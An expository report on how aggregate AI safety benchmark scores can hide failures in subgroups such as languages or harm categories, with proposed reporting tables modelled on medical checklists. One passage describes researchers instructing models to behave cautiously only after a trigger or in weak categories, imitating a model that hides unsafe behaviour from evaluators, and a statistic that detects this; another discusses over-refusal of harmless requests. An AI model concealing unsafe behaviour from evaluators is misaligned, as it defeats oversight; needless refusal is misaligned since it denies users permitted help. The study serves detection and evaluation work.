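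The reliability estimate is zero because the models' overall averages differed no more than they would if each model's strengths and weaknesses were spread randomly across the four benchmarks. The estimate of V was slightly negative, which is impossible for a variance, so Gringras set it to zero. Gringras concludes that no consistent trait of overall safety exists. The calculation that reliability would stay at zero with twelve benchmarks adds no evidence for this, because it assumes that V is zero. With only six models, the data are compatible with both no reliability and a fairly reliable composite, so they neither justify trusting a composite nor show that every composite is meaningless.

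The averages can still be accurate when the reliability is zero, since each is based on more than 10,000 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 answered safely 80.4% of the time, and the other five models did so between 66.6% and 69.7% of the time. Someone who cares about exactly these four benchmarks, in these proportions, can rely on Opus's lead, but the analysis gives no reason to expect the same lead on a fifth benchmark of a different kind.

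These findings conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues describe safety as one-dimensional, but MultiJail tests only how models respond to harmful requests, and their one trait is probably close to what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness. A judge model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, so some of the refusals that earn a good score may be over-refusals. Gringras combined truthfulness, bias, sycophancy and a mixture of refusal and over-refusal. The other studies suggest that several of these have little in common, so one would expect low reliability. An average over kinds of harmful request therefore has better support than an average over different safety properties.

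### Composites that need no common trait

A composite score can be useful even if its parts are unrelated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn baby's condition. The signs need not correlate, because doctors use the total to decide whether a baby needs help, and any of the signs can be a reason for concern. A safety index could similarly estimate total harm. Factor analysis would then be the wrong test, and the index's designers would have to defend the weights instead.

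Suppose that model A answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely and refuses 20% of harmless ones, while model B does so for 6% and 5%. One request in 100 is harmful. If an unsafe answer costs c times as much as a needless refusal, the expected costs per 1,000 requests are

- A: 10 × 0.02 × c + 990 × 0.20 = 0.2c + 198
- B: 10 × 0.06 × c + 990 × 0.05 = 0.6c + 49.5

A is the better choice only if c is above about 371. A customer running a homework app and one running a chemistry service could reasonably choose different values of c, and each would get a single ranking suited to their use. Using a plain average of the two success rates involves the same kind of judgment but leaves it unstated. The average is 89% for A and 94.5% for B, however serious the harm.

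A composite score can rank models sensibly and still be a poor guide to whether a model is safe enough. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six models' HELM Safety averages and their scores on the five component tests. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 and DeepSeek R1 0.87, but they scored only 0.40 and 0.47 on HarmBench. No model scored below 0.92 on any of the other four tests. The averages put the six models in nearly the same order as HarmBench, so they would be adequate for a buyer who wanted only a ranking. But a regulator who required an average of at least 0.80 would approve Grok-4 despite its HarmBench score.

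### How one trait leaves room for rare failures

A single trait describes how models differ, and a model can rank high on it yet fail often on the hardest prompts. Suppose the Rasch model holds exactly and a model has an ability of 4. It answers safely 98% of the time on ordinary prompts of difficulty 0, but only 27% of the time on a rare type of prompt of difficulty 5. If the rare type makes up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is about 2.5%. A model with higher ability would fail less often on both types.

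Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts that every model failed or every model passed, because these do not help to distinguish between models. This is sensible for estimating traits, but the prompts that every model fails may be the most important ones for safety. Short tests can also miss small subgroups. A random selection of 25 questions has only a 22% chance of including any from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the benchmark.

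A small subgroup can also depend on a trait of its own without much effect on the eigenvalues. Suppose that 294 of 300 prompts correlate at 0.3 with one another, while the other six correlate at 0.9 with one another and not at all with the rest. The first two eigenvalues are 1 + 293 × 0.3 = 88.9 and 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, a ratio of about 16. This is more than twice the ratio for MultiJail, yet a reader could not tell from a model's overall score how it handles those six prompts.

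MultiJail itself contains large exceptions. The configurations agreed only moderately on which harm categories were hardest (0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1), so configurations with the same overall score can have different weak spots. Some individual prompts were also much harder in one language than expected from the general trait. For a question about sending anthrax by post, Zhang and colleagues estimated an extra difficulty (τ) of 4.9 in Swahili. Even with a multiplier (α) of 1, below the average of 2.72, that alone would cut a model's chance of a safe answer from 95% to about 12%. A faulty translation could be the cause, since no native speaker rated the Swahili prompts.

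Evaluators can check whether a model's answers fit its single score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible during a HarmBench test, to imitate a model that hides unsafe behaviour from evaluators. When the instruction applied to every request, the typical model's score (its estimated ability) rose by 1.69 on the log-odds scale. When it applied only to the model's weakest harm category or only after a trigger phrase, the score rose by 0.24 to 0.35, which an evaluator could easily overlook. But a statistic that compares the pattern of answers with the pattern expected at that ability flagged 28 of the 31 runs in which the instruction applied only to the weakest category. It also flagged 10% of the unaltered models, a false alarm rate the team had chosen in advance. The same check might reveal a model that is much less safe in one category than expected from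 its overall score, if the test has enough prompts in that category.

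## What safety reports should disclose about subgroups

Readers can tell whether a headline score hides failures in a subgroup only if they have the results for each subgroup, and usually only the people who ran the test can supply them. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, and their checklists for reporting studies cover most of what a safety report should include.

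### Reporting rules in medicine

The main checklist for reporting randomised trials is CONSORT, which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) is the equivalent for observational studies, in which researchers do not decide who receives a treatment. A benchmark that gives every model the same prompts is closer to a trial, while a comparison based on live traffic is an observational study.

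Neither checklist requires researchers to analyze subgroups. CONSORT does require them to report any subgroup analyses they did, and to say which they planned in advance (prespecified) and which they added later (post hoc). This makes it harder to publish only the flattering results, and readers who know how many subgroups a developer tested can allow for improvements that would appear by chance.

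STROBE also asks researchers to explain how they grouped numerical variables and to give the boundaries. A safety report that separates short conversations from long ones should therefore state the cut-off. Otherwise, a developer could try several cut-offs and keep the one that makes the model look best.

CONSORT requires the number of people lost or excluded from each treatment group, the reasons, and how the analysis handled missing data. STROBE asks for the number of people with missing data on each variable. If the sickest patients drop out of one treatment group, the treatment will look better than it is. A model that skips the hardest questions will look better than it is for the same reason.

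For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT requires both absolute and relative effects. A relative effect alone can exaggerate a benefit because the same risk ratio can mean many prevented cases or very few, as in the earlier stroke example. An absolute effect alone can also mislead, because a rise of 0.01 percentage points sounds trivial even if it doubles the rate of a very serious failure. CONSORT also asks for the number of people in each analysis and a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval.

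### What AI guidance asks for

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a released AI model. They wanted developers to report separate results for groups of people, such as women or older people, and for combinations, such as older women. Model cards were voluntary, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that documentation of this kind, which evaluators must fill in by hand, has not been widely adopted.

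The MLCommons benchmark described earlier went further and graded each system by its worst hazard category, but this rule applies only to those who use the benchmark.

The US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Item-level results show how the model did on each prompt, so readers could calculate the rate for any subgroup if each prompt were labeled with its language, topic and other features. But the draft's wording makes item-level reporting optional, and the draft focuses more on what models can do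 than on how safely they behave.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to add worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity, because an average counts returning a file in the wrong format the same as deleting a company's database. They also want results from repeated runs, because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix or work around than one that fails on different tasks each time, even if their average scores are equal.

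In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil society organisations ask for results by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics when models are used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. Even a careful evaluation can miss discrimination entirely if nobody set out to look for it. The Alliance had tried out the draft on a test of whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that the draft gives them too little guidance on discrimination at that stage.

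NIST may be reluctant to adopt this language. A NIST presentation (2026) lists, among government AI policies, a revision of its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework is a separate document, and the listed item does not mention subgroup results.

International guidance has a different gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to identify the components of what they measure and to measure them separately, or at least without confusing them. This would support separate results for, say, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But the guidance excludes refusal tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation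 of results, so it does not apply to most of the safety rates that can mask a subgroup failure.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, in an appendix to its safety and security chapter. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. A developer could hardly demonstrate this for Zulu speakers by testing only in English, so the code gives developers a reason to test in the languages their users speak. But a developer could meet all three requirements without publishing results by language.

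### What developers publish

Reports often lack even basic details of how a test was run. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as how random the answers were allowed to be. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

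These figures may overstate the problem because they come from a shared database, where a setting that a developer mentions deep in a long report could count as missing if nobody copied it over. Still, the missing details matter when results conflict. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so readers can rarely check a developer's figure against anyone else's.

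Reuel and colleagues store each score under five headings: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark (or split) and the measure. In their example, the headings show that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in the MATH-500 benchmark. Safety results by language or topic would fit under the same headings. But evaluators can leave fields blank, so the system shows subgroup results only if someone has produced them.

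In the safety documents discussed earlier, Anthropic reported its results on suicide and self-harm separately, whereas OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests for GPT-5.5 Instant. If that model had improved on hate and declined by the same amount on harassment, the merged test would have shown no change.

The report on A.X K2 uses 224 Korean prompts across five harm domains, or about 45 per domain if evenly divided. At the model's overall unsafe rate of 12.1%, the margin of error for one domain would be nearly 10 percentage points. Results for each domain would be worth publishing, but they could reveal only large differences.

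### A minimum table

The table below shows what a developer could publish for an invented model. The developer chose five languages before the test and gave the model 3,850 harmful requests. Each language's weight is its expected share of harmful requests in real use.

| Language | Prompts | Unscored answers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe rate (95% interval) | Range if unscored answers count | Weight |
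|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 1.0% (0.7% to 1.6%) | 1.0% to 2.0% | 70% |
| Spanish | 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 1.5% (0.9% to 2.5%) | 1.5% to 2.5% | 20% |
| Hindi | 500 | 10 | 12 | 2.4% (1.4% to 4.2%) | 2.4% to 4.4% | 7% |
| Swahili | 300 | 15 | 24 | 8.4% (5.7% to 12.2%) | 8.0% to 13.0% | 2% |
| Zulu | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0.0% (0.0% to 7.4%) | 0.0% to 4.0% | 1% |
| All prompts, unweighted | 3,850 | 57 | 71 | 1.9% (1.5% to 2.4%) | 1.8% to 3.3% | |
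| Standardised total | | | | 1.35% (1.0% to 1.7%) | 1.3% to 2.5% | 100% |

The unsafe rate leaves out unscored answers. The next column counts all of them first as safe and then as unsafe.

The standardised total is lower than the unweighted rate because Swahili makes up 8% of the test but only 2% of expected requests. Neither total shows the 8.4% failure rate in Swahili. Swahili requests account for about an eighth of the unsafe answers expected in real use.

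Zulu has the lowest observed failure rate, but it was tested on so few prompts that its true rate could be seven times the English one. The interval for the standardised total ignores this uncertainty, because the usual formula treats a subgroup with no observed failures as if its true rate were exactly zero. The effect is small here because Zulu's weight is 1%, so even a true rate of 7.4% would add only 0.07 points to the total.

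Unscored answers add more uncertainty than sampling error does. Sampling error alone puts the upper limit of the standardised total at 1.7%, but the total would be 2.5% if all 57 unscored answers were unsafe. The developer would probably learn more by having people label those answers than by testing another thousand English prompts.

A second table with the same columns should give over-refusal rates for harmless requests. The report should also list important subgroups the developer did not test. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their review explicitly described limitations of this kind.

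Publishing the weight given to each subgroup lets readers check the total score and recalculate it with their own weights. For example, Yu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse each type of harmful request by that type's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a rate about 7 times as high. Requests for sexual content were also about 119 times as common, so the expected number that the model failed to refuse was about 820 times as high.

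Because Yu and colleagues published both sets of inputs, readers can also see that two of their four results are wrong. Their table lists violence and extremism at 1.15% of all queries and sexual content at 0.12%, but the inputs give 0.15% and 0.90%. The errors make violence and extremism look like the most frequent problem, when sexual content should rank first.

Most elements of the language table have direct counterparts in the medical checklists. The range, the weights and the standardised total come from the statistics instead, although epidemiologists have long standardised death rates the same way.

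| Element | Basis |
|---|---|
| Choice of subgroups, and whether it was made in advance | CONSORT |
| Number of prompts and unsafe answers | CONSORT |
| 95% intervals | CONSORT and STROBE |
| Number of unscored answers | CONSORT and STROBE |
| Range if unscored answers count | Statistics |
| Weights and standardised total | Statistics |

The report should also give the judge's error rates in each language, since a judge that raises more false alarms in Swahili could produce much of the gap. The international guidance recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, but a sample that represents the whole test would contain very few Swahili answers.

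### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer that wants to show an improvement should publish the same counts for both models. Readers can then calculate the risk difference and the risk ratio, which satisfies the medical rule on absolute and relative effects without extra columns.

The number of unsafe answers from each model doesn't show how strong the evidence of improvement is. Suppose the previous model gave unsafe answers to 36 of the 285 scored Swahili prompts and the new one to 24. The new model could have fixed 12 failures and introduced none, or fixed 32 and introduced 20. In the first case, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop (p = 0.0005). In the second, the evidence of improvement is weak (p ≈ 0.1), and 20 prompts that used to get a safe answer now get an unsafe one.

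Only item-level results can distinguish the two. CONSORT similarly requires trial reports to state where and how others can get anonymised data on each participant. A model's developer could publish a file with one row per prompt, giving a code number, the language, the topic and each model's result. The file could leave out the prompts themselves and still let outsiders divide the results in ways the developer had not considered.

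### Small subgroups, cost and selective reporting

It is better to report Swahili and Zulu in separate rows, with intervals next to the rates, than to combine them. The combined rate of 7.2% would be steadier, but it would suggest a problem in Zulu that nobody has observed and make the one in Swahili look smaller. Developers could reasonably object that rows like the one for Zulu do more harm than good, because a journalist might report that the model is perfectly safe in Zulu, or a competitor might seize on a single failure. If a language matters to a developer's users, the remedy is to test more prompts in it.

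More prompts cost money, and the cost grows quickly if evaluators want to test every combination of features. Ten languages, twelve topics and five types of user make 600 combinations, which would require 180,000 prompts at 300 each. A developer can avoid most of this cost by publishing one table for each feature and testing only the combinations it has particular reason to worry about, such as self-harm among teenagers. Failures in other combinations may remain hidden.

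Good translations and human checks of the judge are harder to scale than generating answers, because they need people who speak each language. Generating the answers is rarely the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues, for example, collected and graded about 1.9 million for their study of ten languages. NFHA found human checks essential in its housing test, where people reading the raw data discovered invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

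Selective reporting is a more serious problem, because a detailed table gives a developer more results to choose from. If the five languages were weighted equally, the invented model's overall failure rate would be 2.7% instead of 1.35%. A developer that chose the weights after seeing the results could halve its published failure rate without changing any of the model's answers. Publishing the subgroups, weights and exclusion rules before the test would prevent this. CONSORT similarly requires trial authors to say where readers can find the protocol and the analysis plan.

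A plan made in advance can still leave out the subgroups in which the developer expects to do badly. An outside body could reduce this risk by setting a minimum list of subgroups, such as speakers of each language in which the developer sells its product. Developers should also report failures they find outside the planned subgroups and label them as post hoc. Otherwise, they could leave out a new danger just because they had not predicted it.

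### Private data and known weaknesses

Results by ethnicity, health or religion raise privacy concerns mainly when they come from real conversations. In a benchmark, evaluators can write the user's identity into the prompt, as researchers did when they told Gemma that a user was Black or White. This uses no real person's data, but a model may respond differently to a stated identity than to clues about identity in an ordinary conversation.

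With live traffic, a developer may want to leave out groups that are too small to keep their members anonymous. If the developer deleted only the Zulu row from the table above and kept the total, anyone could recover the Zulu count by subtracting the other four counts from 71. The developer would also have to hide a second row or give only a rounded total.

Publishing the table would give attackers little help, because they could easily find out for themselves which language to use. If each harmful request in Swahili has an independent 8.4% chance of getting an unsafe answer, someone who tries 20 has an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% in English. Keeping the rate secret would delay such a person by perhaps an hour, while leaving Swahili speakers and the companies that serve them unaware of the risk.

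Publishing the prompts that made a model fail is more dangerous than publishing the failure rates, especially for topics such as biological weapons. The prompts also stop being a useful test once developers can train on them. Keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST has started to test models on data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. An evaluator who keeps the prompts secret can still publish the number of prompts and failures in each subgroup.

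For the most dangerous topics, a developer could give the full results to outside evaluators and publish only a summary, at least until it has fixed the problem. The public must then trust people whose work it cannot check. The US government has been even more secretive about its voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had released neither the document nor the measures it would use. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. If the measures are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone looked at subgroups. Evaluators could keep dangerous prompts secret and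 still publish the list of subgroups, the number of prompts in each and the rule for passing.

### Whether a checklist would change anything

The medical evidence on checklists is encouraging but mixed. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist published more complete reports on 25 of its 27 items than journals that did not. The review cannot show that endorsement was the cause, since better journals may also be more likely to endorse it.

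Researchers also leave out individual items. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trial reports it examined gave both an absolute and a relative effect with confidence intervals. Most also described missing data poorly. The review suggests that the event rates in each treatment group, plus one measure of effect, might be enough for readers. This is a good reason to ask AI developers for simple counts, which they already have, before more elaborate statistics.

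Medical journals can refuse a paper that omits required information, but AI developers publish their own system cards, so large customers are better placed to insist on disclosure. NIST expects evaluation reports to inform decisions about buying AI, and a government department or hospital could make the subgroup table a condition of its contract. It could also specify which languages to test and what weights to use in the aggregate score, since it knows more than the developer about who will use the model.
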